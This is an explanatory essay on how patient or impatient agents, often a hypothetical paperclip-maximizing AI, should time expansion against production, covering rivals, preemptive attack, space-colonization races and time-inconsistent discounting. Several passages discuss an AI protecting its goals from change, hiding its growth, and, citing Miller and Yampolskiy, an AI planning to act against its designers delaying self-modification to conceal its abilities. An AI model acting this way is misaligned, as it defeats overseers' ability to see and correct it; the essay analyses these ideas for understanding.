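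Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one whose goal is to accumulate power. Once switched on, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore leaves the specialist off, because it would have the same problem controlling a stronger AI that humans would have controlling the paperclip maker. It can still use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them.

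The paperclip maker might try to avoid the problem by building a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it gathers. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had gathered enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would have reason to keep resources for itself and stay switched on. He leaves open a more serious difficulty, which is that an AI able to make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal doesn't have to trust a separate specialist and can expand. He says the model gives conditions that would offer some reassurance if they held, and that it is not a call for complacency.

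His model has no growth rate or deadline, but the same concern affects timing. The earlier agent, with 10% growth and a 4% hazard rate, has an expected stock that grows by 6% a year. Delegating could raise its growth rate to 20%, but the risk that its delegates seize everything would add 15 percentage points to its annual hazard rate. Its expected stock would then grow by only 1% a year, so it should expand more slowly and keep control. An agent that turns down faster growth may therefore be just as patient and ambitious as one that accepts it.

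### Waiting millions of years for a little more safety

Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety can matter far more than speed to an agent that doesn't discount. He estimated that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays colonising our local supercluster of galaxies, even if each star could support only ten billion biological humans. This "astronomical waste" alone might lead anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible to conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can.

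Bostrom draws a different conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, whereas a disaster could destroy all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A paperclip maximizer without time preference would have the same reason to spend a very long time making its expansion safe before starting it.

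Even slight discounting greatly shortens the delay an agent should accept. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of success from 50% to 51%, after which output continues at a steady rate for a very long time. An agent that discounts at 1% a year should wait at most about two years, and one that discounts at 0.1% should wait at most about 20. An agent that doesn't discount but faces a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster while it waits should also wait at most about 20 years, because by then the added risk would cancel the gain. Waiting millions of years is worthwhile only if the wait is almost perfectly safe.

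The trade-off also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considers people who care only about those already alive or certain to exist. They also have reason to avoid disasters, but everyone now living might die before a safe, slow programme is complete. Ordinary mortality acts as a hazard rate for them, so they should give more weight to speed than someone who values all possible future lives equally.

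### Human plans to wait for centuries

People have occasionally tried to delay a benefit well beyond their own lifetimes. In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years, of which £100,000 would pay for public works. The rest would grow to about £4 million over another century.

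Both funds survived until the 1990s, but neither reached the £4 million he had hoped for, which was then roughly $7 million. Boston's was worth about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Over 200 years, a difference in annual returns of less than half a percentage point is enough to produce the gap between the two cities. The purpose also changed. As apprenticeship declined, demand for the loans dwindled, and the managers put money into other investments. Some of Franklin's descendants sued unsuccessfully for the Philadelphia fund.

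The economist Philip Trammell has studied when such delays make sense for charity, in work on patient philanthropy. Interest rates partly reflect the impatience of other savers and borrowers, so a donor who cares equally about people at every date can gain by investing now and giving later. The donor has to weigh the return against the risk that the fund will be expropriated, for example by a government, and the risk that future managers will use it for something the donor wouldn't support, both of which work like a hazard rate.

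Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, with a 0.5% yearly risk of expropriation and a 1% yearly risk that its managers abandon the donor's purpose. The expected value of the fund, counting only money still serving that purpose, grows by 3.5% a year and multiplies about 1,100 times in 200 years. But the chance that the fund lasts that long with its purpose intact is only 5%. A donor who is one of many and cares about their combined impact could reasonably accept those odds, but one who wants to be confident of helping somebody should give at least part of the money now. If the risk of a change in purpose were 4.5% instead of 1%, the two risks would cancel the whole return, and waiting would gain nothing unless the money could do more good later.

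## Adding rivals

An agent that spends resources on output grows more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything, so its share of the total shrinks. Rivals may also take unclaimed resources before the agent reaches them. Both risks can be reasons to expand for longer. But a rival that sees the agent growing may attack while it still can, which can be a reason to stop expanding early.

### How slower growers lose share

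Suppose two agents start with equal stocks of wire, and both stocks grow at 10% a year. One agent turns 1% of its stock into paperclips each year, and the other reinvests everything. The first agent's share of the wire falls from half to about 27% after 100 years, 12% after 200 and under 1% after 500. Its share after t years is 1/(1 + e^(0.01t)), which depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so it would fall just as fast whether both stocks grew at 3% or 30%.

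After a century, the agent that spends some of its wire on paperclips has about 8,100 times the wire it started with. It has also turned about 900 times its starting stock into paperclips, while its rival has made none. If it wants only to make paperclips, and more wire is always available, its falling share of the wire doesn't matter, and it should follow the same plan as if it were alone.

A falling share of resources matters to an agent that cares about rank or needs influence over others, such as votes in a company. It also matters to anyone forecasting who will control resources in the distant future. If many agents compete for long enough, the patient ones may end up with most of the resources, even if they started as a small minority. An agent that has grown rich through such competition is therefore likely to be more patient than a newly created one.

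### When the most patient agent owns everything

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the conjecture for an economy that has settled into a constant state. The most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

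The reason is that capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful. Say the most patient household discounts at 3% a year and the others at 5%. While capital is scarce and earns 8%, everyone has a reason to save. Once the return falls to 4%, the patient household still gains by saving, but the others would rather spend what they have. The return settles at 3%, where the patient household is content to keep its capital constant and nobody else wants to own any.

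Becker's result leaves open whether an economy ever reaches this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does if time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's own model, so that from some date onward the most patient household owns everything. If households make decisions in separate periods, the proof fails without further assumptions about production. Economists have constructed examples in which the economy fluctuates forever, or in which the most patient household itself repeatedly runs out of capital.

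If the return never falls, more than one household can keep getting richer. The economist Hayashi notes that at a constant interest rate, households divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks toward zero or subsistence. In the earlier example of logarithmic value, an agent uses a fraction of its stock each year equal to its discount rate, ρ. With 10% growth, an agent that discounts at 5% grows richer and one that discounts at 12% grows poorer. A third that discounts at 1% becomes far richer than the first over time, without taking anything from it.

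These households can't borrow, so the impatient ones at least keep their wages. Mitra and Sorger report that Bewley studied an economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on any future income. Impatient households there can sell their future wages, and after some date they consume nothing.

Beliefs matter in such markets as well as patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when markets are complete, survival depends only on agents' discount factors and beliefs. Suppose two agents with logarithmic value bet against each other once a year on a fair coin, and one of them believes that heads has a 60% chance. The mistaken agent's wealth shrinks by about 2% a year relative to the other's, the same effect as if its discount rate were two percentage points higher. It would therefore lose in the long run to an agent with correct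 beliefs whose discount rate was one percentage point higher than its own.

How quickly returns to output diminish does not affect survival in this setting, although it had a large effect on how fast an agent should produce. This is partly because *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. But in an economy that keeps growing, Ramsey's rule implies that an agent with a higher η than an equally patient rival increases its output more slowly, so it loses share.

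The result can also fail in other ways:

- **Incomplete markets.** If agents can't trade claims on every possible event, Blume and Easley found that diminishing returns can matter for survival after all, and the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs.
- **Unequal returns.** An agent that earns 12% and spends 1% grows faster than one that earns 10% and spends nothing.
- **Insecure property.** If a government or a thief takes 2% a year from the largest fortune and leaves smaller ones alone, an agent that is one percentage point less patient can overtake its owner.
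- **New arrivals.** Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy that people keep entering with no wealth. In some cases, agents other than the most patient also hold capital in the long run.

Surviving is also different from succeeding by one's own standards. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximize the expected discounted total of the dividends they pay their owners. Such firms almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize this total. Similarly, a paperclip maker that never makes paperclips may outlast all its rivals, but that is no reason for an agent that wants paperclips to imitate it.

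### When someone else may take what is left

Rivals do more harm when everyone draws on the same limited supply. If the two earlier agents with equal stocks share only enough wire for about 31,000 times the amount that each started with, the agent that spends 1% a year has about 9,000 units when the supply runs out, counting the paperclips it has made. It would have had about 15,500 if it had reinvested everything, and the loss is permanent because there is no more wire to gather. Without a rival, the same spending would have delayed the agent by about ten years, but it would still have ended up with all 31,000.

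Agents in this position should secure resources first and produce later. This works well if they can fence off a deposit and leave it untouched, but badly if they can claim a resource only by using it up. In the fishing company example, a patient owner had a reason to leave fish in the lake to multiply. If other boats fish there too, they will catch most of the fish the owner leaves, so even a patient owner may help to empty the lake.

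In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied this idea to interstellar colonization. In his model, colonists settle at an "oasis", a star or other concentration of resources. They build up capital there and launch "seeds", small self-sufficient ships, toward other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis from a distance, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists have different values and pass them on. After many generations, only those who have travelled at the highest sustainable average speed are still at the front.

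Colonists must use everything they have to stay at the front. If two seeds from each oasis survived to found new colonies, their owners could leave earlier or fly farther, and would pull ahead. Hanson concludes that at the front, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. All the growth at the oases goes into replacing seeds lost between them. Tougher seeds are therefore extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is the same over every stretch of the journey, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as tough.

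In Hanson's model, a seed is worth less the later it leaves an oasis, because rivals are taking the oases ahead. Colonists should therefore keep building until their local growth rate falls to the rate at which seeds lose value with delay, and then spend nearly all their capital on seeds. If a seed loses 5% of its value with each year of delay, they should leave when growth falls to 5% a year. The same rule applies to an agent whose growth is slowing, except that for colonists the discount rate comes from the rivals' advance. Hanson finds that the colonists themselves have "infinite patience" for any investment whose returns keep pace with the frontier.

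He compares the result to a wildfire. The colonists use up the resources that allow fast growth, leave the rest, and move on quickly. Even those who have fallen far behind try to catch up, as long as they keep their ancestors' values. Nobody stops to make whatever the first colonists wanted, and the race uses up much of the resources they were competing for.

His later chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life in such a race about a million years from now. A lineage can still stay competitive if it leaves a few colonists behind at oases far from the front, because this takes very few of its resources. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so the colonists can keep what they have. The long-run character of a region then depends on what kind of colonists the frontier left behind. Competition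 has little influence over that, and Hanson calls the outcome somewhat arbitrary.

People might also prevent the race. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, threats and rewards no longer reach colonists who are far enough away. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants, and doesn't claim that the race is likely.

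### Does racing use up most of the resources?

How much of the universe would be wasted in a race to colonize it depends on how many stops the colonists make. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so competition acts over many generations. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, there are few generations and much less selection. Sandberg calculates that powering even very fast expansion would take only a tiny part of the resources within a civilization's reach. Using more soon brings little benefit, because dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel.

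He describes two exceptions. A civilization might send huge numbers of probes if most would be lost on the way, or if rivals were already travelling at the speed limit and each extra probe gave it another chance to win. He also warns that if colonists set out with bad rules or none, nobody could correct them later, and the waste could still be enormous.

In a race, an agent that leaves later can still arrive first if its ship saves more time in flight than the agent spent waiting. For ships travelling at close to the speed of light over a billion light years, a gain of only a billionth of that speed makes waiting a year worthwhile.

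Sandberg gives an example in which investing first beats an early start. One group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to send probes to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A weaker group's probes would take 361 years if it launched them immediately. But if it first collects resources from nearby systems, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It has to collect for at least seven years to make its probes fast enough, but for no more than about 40, or the stronger group will arrive first. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby systems itself.

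### Expanding quickly without giving up the goal

Shulman argued in 2012 that Hanson's frontier has room for civilizations that want something other than expansion, even though it seems to exclude them. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and produce happy lives after that.

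The Eudaimonians are slower because they have to carry their goal with them. A probe already needs an enormous amount of information to navigate and build factories, and instructions to produce happy lives later might add a billionth to that. Since the data makes up only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggested that the probe would be slower by perhaps one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance differences, such as the distances between stars or damage from meteorites, would matter far more.

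This is much better than spending 1% a year on output, which lost the paperclip maker almost half its share within a century. The Eudaimonians avoid that loss by producing nothing during the race. They even join in the waste, burning resources for speed as long as this increases the amount they can eventually turn into happy lives. As the unclaimed territory runs out, extra speed gains them less and less, and they have no reason to burn the last systems they reach.

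Shulman's argument depends on the race being finite. If unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, any loss of speed would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. In our universe, the expansion of space puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends long before such a small handicap matters.

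One objection in the comments was that a probe's goals might change as it copied itself, and that copies caring only about expansion would then take over the frontier. Shulman had argued that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes such changes far less likely than mutations in animals. That addresses copying errors, but a civilization would also have to make sure its probes did not deliberately revise their goals.

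Another objection was that the Eudaimonians might have to spend everything they gained on defence. Shulman replied that the distances between stars would make attack difficult. He accepted that the need for defence could interfere with very slow plans, such as using a star's energy over trillions of years, but said that a civilization under threat could still use its resources quickly.

Another commenter agreed that the strategy works for those who control enough of the frontier, but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The Eudaimonians must put off what they want for billions of years while behaving exactly like a civilization that doesn't want it. Shulman answered that programming this patience into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. An observer watching the frontier couldn't easily tell the two civilizations apart until the expansion ended.

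### Attacking for fear of being second

So far, rivals have competed only for unclaimed resources, but they can also attack. Suppose A and B each decide whether to wait or attack without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how much each side values the result.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

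Both sides like peace best. If A is sure that B will wait, it should wait too and get 10 instead of 7. But if it expects an attack, it should attack as well and get 3 instead of nothing. A does better by attacking whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to attack. B reasons the same way, so a war can begin between two sides that both want peace, because each suspects the other will attack out of fear.

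Now suppose A is expanding fast and B can see it. In ten years A will be strong enough to dictate terms, so peace today is worth only 6 to B. B now prefers to attack even if it is certain that A will wait, since attacking then brings it 7. If A realizes this, it should attack too, and both sides get 3. B attacks because of what A will be able to do, even if A never intended to harm anyone, and a promise from A doesn't help if A could break it once it had grown.

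A growing agent should allow for this when it chooses its switching date. Suppose the agent whose machines build more machines at 10% a year has a deadline of 100 years and no time preference. Its rivals ignore it while it has 100 machines or fewer, but above that it faces a 15% yearly risk that they will destroy it. It reaches 100 machines in year 46. Beyond that point the risk outweighs the growth, so it should stop expanding and make paperclips for the remaining 54 years. It makes about 5,400 units, compared with 81,000 if it could have expanded safely until year 90. An observer who didn't know about the rivals would probably attribute the early switch to impatience.

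The agent might instead hide its growth, but this avoids provoking rivals only as long as the growth stays secret, and rivals who know that others can hide may suspect everyone. Secrecy is similarly tempting in Sandberg's space race. When both groups can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins, so the weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

### What makes waiting safe again

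Trade can restore peace by giving B something to lose if it attacks. If trade with A is worth 4 to B and an attack would end it, the value of peace to B rises from 6 back to 10. B should then wait as long as it thinks A is more likely to wait than to attack. But the trade has to remain valuable to both sides. If B expects A to stop buying once it can make everything itself, the prospect of trade won't reassure B for long.

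An enforceable agreement works more directly. A could promise B a fixed share of whatever it gains, and B would accept peace if the share made it worth more than 7. Someone, such as a court with power over both, must be able to hold A to this promise after A has become the stronger party. Hanson's colonists have no such court, but he suggests that small groups of related colonists might cooperate, which shows how agreements might survive locally without an authority over the whole frontier.

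If holdings are easy to defend, neither side needs to trust the other. Suppose attacking a waiting side now brings only 4, and a waiting side that is attacked keeps 5. Even if A's growth has reduced the value of peace to 6, B does better by waiting whatever A does. B gets 6 instead of 4 if A waits, and 5 instead of 3 if A attacks.

Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations would have such defences because they could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then lose the resources it had used to invade. But this deters only those who attack for gain. A rival that attacks out of fear wants to remove a threat, and may be satisfied if the defender's resources are destroyed. Sandberg allows for this by making an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. Hanson similarly assumes that conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis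 is worth, but says that a civilization might have enough resources for weapons that could destroy one from a distance.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous this would make a settled universe. Phil Torres, writing in Nautilus, draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonizing space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, says his picture of universal mutual fear is largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The danger depends largely on whether destroying a distant settlement takes fewer resources than protecting or hiding one, and nobody knows whether it does.

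### How the threat of a rival brings the date forward

Even without violence, the fear of being second can eliminate the value of waiting. Suppose two firms can each adopt a new technology whose cost is falling. The first to adopt gains 20 if it does so immediately and 10 more for each year it waits, up to 100 in year 8. The other firm adopts later and gains 50. A firm without a rival would wait until year 8. But if one firm plans to adopt in year 8, the other can adopt in year 7 and gain 90 instead of 50. The firm that had planned on year 8 would then prefer year 6, and so on back to year 3, when adopting first also gains 50 and neither firm has a reason to adopt earlier.

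Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of pre-emption leaves the leader no better off than the follower. In the example, the leader could have had 100 but gets 50, because securing first place uses up the whole advantage of being first. They also found that this equality need not hold with more than two firms.

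They also found that both firms can wait if there is little to gain from going first. Suppose each firm would gain 110 if both adopted in year 10. A firm that adopts earlier than the other can gain at most 100, so neither has a reason to do so, and late adoption by both is stable. Early adoption is also possible, because a firm that expects the other to adopt early should still try to adopt first.

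Uncertainty about future demand can make waiting more attractive to both firms. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that can invest several times in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, then in the only equilibrium both invest together on the date that is best for society. A firm also has more reason to wait if it doubts that its rival will act soon. In the earlier example, a firm that could gain 80 in year 6 should wait another year if it is more than 75% sure that the other won't adopt in the meantime.

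Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with even a tiny head start can make its rivals give up before anyone reaches the prize. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leap ahead, for example through a sudden discovery. If it can't, it has little reason to keep spending, and the leader may be able to slow down. But a leader that stops to enjoy its advantage risks losing it when rivals can leap ahead.

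## Checking that the agent will keep to its plan

An agent may reject its planned switching date when that date arrives, because many agents that look reasonable at any one moment are time-inconsistent.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday, the agent will have to choose between 16 units of reward that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values the 16 units at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, it values the 16 units at 16 and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16, even though it has learned nothing new since Monday.

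An agent with a constant discount factor γ would not change its mind. On Monday it compares 16γ with 30γ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30γ. On both days it prefers to wait if γ is above 0.53 and to take the 16 units if γ is below that.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) showed that an agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment if and only if the weights it later gives to rewards are its original weights all multiplied by the same number. This scaling leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, while any other change will reverse some choice. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the agent is consistent only if it discounts by a constant factor per step, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. But if the agent attaches its weights to fixed dates, any pattern of weights is consistent.

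### Five ways of discounting

The table compares five common forms of discounting. The agent is at step k, counting from its first step, and is considering a reward at step t. The table follows Hutter in defining the effective horizon as the number of further steps that carry half of the total remaining weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the same measure for any chosen share of that weight.

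| Discounting | Weight on a reward at step t | Effective horizon | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 14 steps at γ = 0.95 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k))^β | About 1/κ steps if β = 2, and unlimited if β = 1 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Half of the steps left | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | H/2 steps | No |
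| Power | 1/t^β, with β above 1 | About k steps if β = 2 | Yes |

Geometric discounting is the step-by-step version of the exponential discounting in the earlier calculations. With κ = 1 and the same β, hyperbolic and power discounting give identical weights at step 1, although they look different in the table, but their weights differ as the agent ages. The hyperbolic agent restarts the curve at every step, so it always values the next step much less than the current one. The power agent moves along a single curve that gets flatter, so it becomes more patient. Hutter notes that its horizon grows in proportion to its age, and suggests that people are somewhat similar, since a person aged k rarely plans more than another k years ahead.

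An agent can become more patient over time without changing its plan. Suppose a power agent with β = 2 can at any step take one paperclip immediately or commit to receiving two paperclips three steps later. It takes the single paperclip up to step 7 and waits from step 8 onward. It would already have planned this at step 1, so an observer who saw its behavior change at step 8 would be wrong to conclude that it had abandoned a plan.

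The fixed lifetime and the moving horizon differ in the same way. An agent that cares about everything up to year 100 and nothing afterwards keeps to its plan, but one that always cares about the next 20 years may not, because each new year brings another year into view. One example is the agent whose machines can build more machines or make paperclips, with 10% growth, no time preference and no deadline. If it looks 20 years ahead, its best plan is to build for ten years and then make paperclips for ten. A year later it looks 20 years ahead again and makes the same plan, so it never makes a paperclip. The same happens if it looks 11 years ahead, but an agent that looks nine years ahead makes paperclips from the first day.

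### What changing plans can cost

A hyperbolic agent is more likely to stop expanding too soon by its earlier standards. Suppose the agent with machines has a deadline of 100 years and weights output d years away by 1/(1 + 0.1d). Its discount rate is 10% a year for the immediate future but less than 1% for output a century away. At the start, the last decades look about equally distant, so it plans to switch to production in about year 89. As those decades approach, the differences between them matter more to it, and it switches in about year 83. It makes roughly 68,000 units instead of 81,000. By its original preferences, the early switch loses about 13% of the plan's value.

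Knowing about the problem in advance would not change this date. If the agent realizes that it will want to produce from year 83, it has no better use for the machines before then, and when year 83 comes it will still prefer to start. To keep to its original plan, it would need a way to prevent itself from switching, such as machines with a timer.

An agent that considers only the current step and the next loses all of its reward because, as we have already seen, it puts off collecting forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 the agent plans to collect at step 2, but at step 2 it sees the larger reward at step 3 and plans to collect then instead.

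An agent with a constant discount factor always collects. Even with a γ of 0.5, it takes 1/2 immediately, so a very impatient agent does better here than one that keeps revising its plan and earns nothing. Hutter's lazy immortal agent also earns nothing, although it never changes its plan, so checking that an agent is consistent does not establish that it will stop delaying.

The two-step agent can do better if it knows that it will reconsider, because it can then treat its later choices as other players' moves and predict them. Suppose its policy is to collect at every even-numbered step, if it hasn't already, and wait at every odd-numbered one. At step 1 it expects to collect 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 it expects to wait at step 3, which would leave it with nothing in the two steps it cares about, so it collects. Changing the choice at any single step would not make the agent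 better off by its preferences at that step. Collecting at odd-numbered steps instead has the same property but yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a policy with this property exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be several, and the theory doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle on the best.

Foresight can also make an agent give up an investment. In another example, an agent can take an immediate reward that it values at 8, or continue with a plan that it values at 9. The plan works only if the agent keeps to it at the next step, but by then its weights will have changed and it will prefer a quick reward that it now values at only 5 in total. The agent should therefore take the 8. An observer might think that it was impatient, but it would have waited if it could have trusted its later choice.

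Small inconsistencies usually do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its initial preferences, is limited by the total of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a discount factor are therefore not a serious problem, and neither is ignoring the very distant future if the cutoff is far enough away. But the changes add up, and in the worst case the loss comes close to the limit. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving horizon, but they are seldom seriously inconsistent, probably because few strategic games offer a reward that keeps improving while the player waits.

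### A simulated choice between 4 points and 1,000

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several forms of discounting on a simulated agent, using the web-based platform described in *AIXIjs* (2017). At each step, the agent could take 4 points or move along a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 points on the sixth. Taking the 4 points sent it back to the beginning of the path. The agent was given all of this information, so it had nothing to learn.

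Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792 points, and one that always followed the path earned 33,000. With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and always followed the path when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it moved erratically between the two. The researchers detected no inconsistent choices at any γ, as the theory predicts.

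We can check the threshold by hand. One trip along the path takes six steps, in which the agent could have collected 4 points six times. The two are equally good when

1,000γ⁵ = 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵),

which gives a γ of about 0.36. At 0.4, the path is worth 10.2 points and the small rewards 6.6, so a perfect planner would have followed the path. At 0.5, it is worth about four times as much as the small rewards. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the two options were nearly equal at 0.5, but the calculation suggests that the planning method was the main problem. The agent estimated the value of its options by sampling possible sequences of actions, and a random sequence of six actions follows the whole path only once in 64 tries.

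An observer who saw the agent with a γ of 0.4 take the 4 points would wrongly conclude that its γ was below 0.36. An agent's choices depend on how well it plans as well as how much it cares about the future, so a weak planner can look impatient.

One of the hyperbolic agents kept procrastinating. At every step it planned to take 4 points now and set out on the path at the next step, so all 200 of its actions contradicted the plan it had made a step earlier. The other hyperbolic agents behaved consistently, because for them one option was better at every step. The exact settings are less reliable than this pattern, because in the formula that Lamont and colleagues print, a larger κ makes an agent less patient, but they report that the agents with larger values were the far-sighted ones.

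The agent with power discounting took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between it and the path, and finally followed the path every time. It earned 15,412 points and made no inconsistent choices. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to its growing horizon. The theory does predict growing patience, but with the β of 1.01 that they used, the path should have been worth about 17 times as much as the small rewards even at step 1. The planner's limits probably explain much of the early short-sightedness here too, so the experiment is better evidence that such an agent keeps to its plans than that it needs 100 steps to become patient.

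### Would an agent change its own patience?

Some AI systems might be able to edit their own goals, including how they discount. An impatient exponential discounter would have no reason to make itself more patient, even though patient agents end up with more, because it would judge the change by its current preferences.

Suppose the agent with machines discounts at 12% a year, with 10% growth and a deadline of 100 years. It should produce from the first day, a plan it values at about 8.3 units. If it changed its discount rate to 1%, it would expand until year 89 and make far more paperclips. But by its present preferences, those distant paperclips are worth only about one unit, so the change would lose nearly 90% of the value it could achieve. The agent understands that a patient version of itself would be pleased with the result, but it cares too little about such distant paperclips to make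 the change.

This is a special case of a standard argument that agents will protect their goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the two goals is the number of paperclips, which favours keeping the old goal.

An agent can sometimes have reason to change its own preferences when other agents respond to the change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent might deliberately acquire a dislike of giving in to blackmail if potential blackmailers could see the change. An impatient agent could similarly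 gain by becoming patient if partners would then trust it with long-term agreements, as long as the benefits came soon enough for it to value them now.

A hyperbolic discounter has a stronger reason to edit itself, because its later preferences already threaten its present plans. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. If the agent in their example made this change on Monday, then on Tuesday m would be 1. The 16 units would be worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 units 30/3 = 10, as on Monday, so the agent would wait for the 30 units.

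The new formula attaches the agent's weights to dates, which turns hyperbolic discounting into a form of power discounting. This makes the agent consistent, and also steadily more patient over time. Before the change, postponing a reward from today to tomorrow always halves its value, but a hundred days after the change it reduces the value by only about 1%. Measuring the agent's patience before it edits itself would therefore badly underestimate how long it might later be willing to wait.

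Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first. Its designers may have prevented it from editing its goals, or it may dislike doing so. An AI planning to act against its designers might put off the change to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. An agent racing to claim distant resources might also put it off, since even a tiny delay in the race would leave it with fewer resources.

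The agent might hold its later self to the plan in other ways, for example by giving it less information or intelligence, so that following the old plan seems safer than making a new one. This works badly over long periods, because the agent would have to foresee every important situation while leaving itself less able to deal with surprises. Two copies with the same weights could also disagree because of how time is measured. If one had travelled at close to the speed of light, less time would have passed for it.

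They also claim that an AI whose goal emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This is true if the AI weights rewards by how far away they are. It is less clear if the AI's goal refers to particular dates or to the total at the end, and an agent that doesn't discount is consistent. They have better grounds for saying that an AI that copied human preferences might copy human inconsistency. That possibility is one reason to test whether language models make hyperbolic choices.

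An agent can keep to its plan even if its discount rate falls with distance in time. Sozou's agent, for example, is unsure how dangerous its situation is. It becomes more patient only because surviving lowers its estimate of the danger, as it would have predicted.

Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent able to borrow and lend freely at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, however it discounts the things it wants. Its choices about money may therefore not reveal how it discounts those things. For example, at 5% interest, it should prefer $110 next year to $100 now even if it is very impatient, because it can borrow more than $100 now against the $110. Offering the agent finished output instead of money avoids this problem, and repeating the offers as the delivery dates approach would show whether it keeps to its plan.

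### Would the goal outlast the delay?

An agent could discount consistently and still fail to produce anything it now values, because its goal might change before the switching date. The usual view is that a rational agent would prevent this, since it is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

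A critic of the paper explains the argument with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and stops painting. According to Southan and colleagues, she therefore never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

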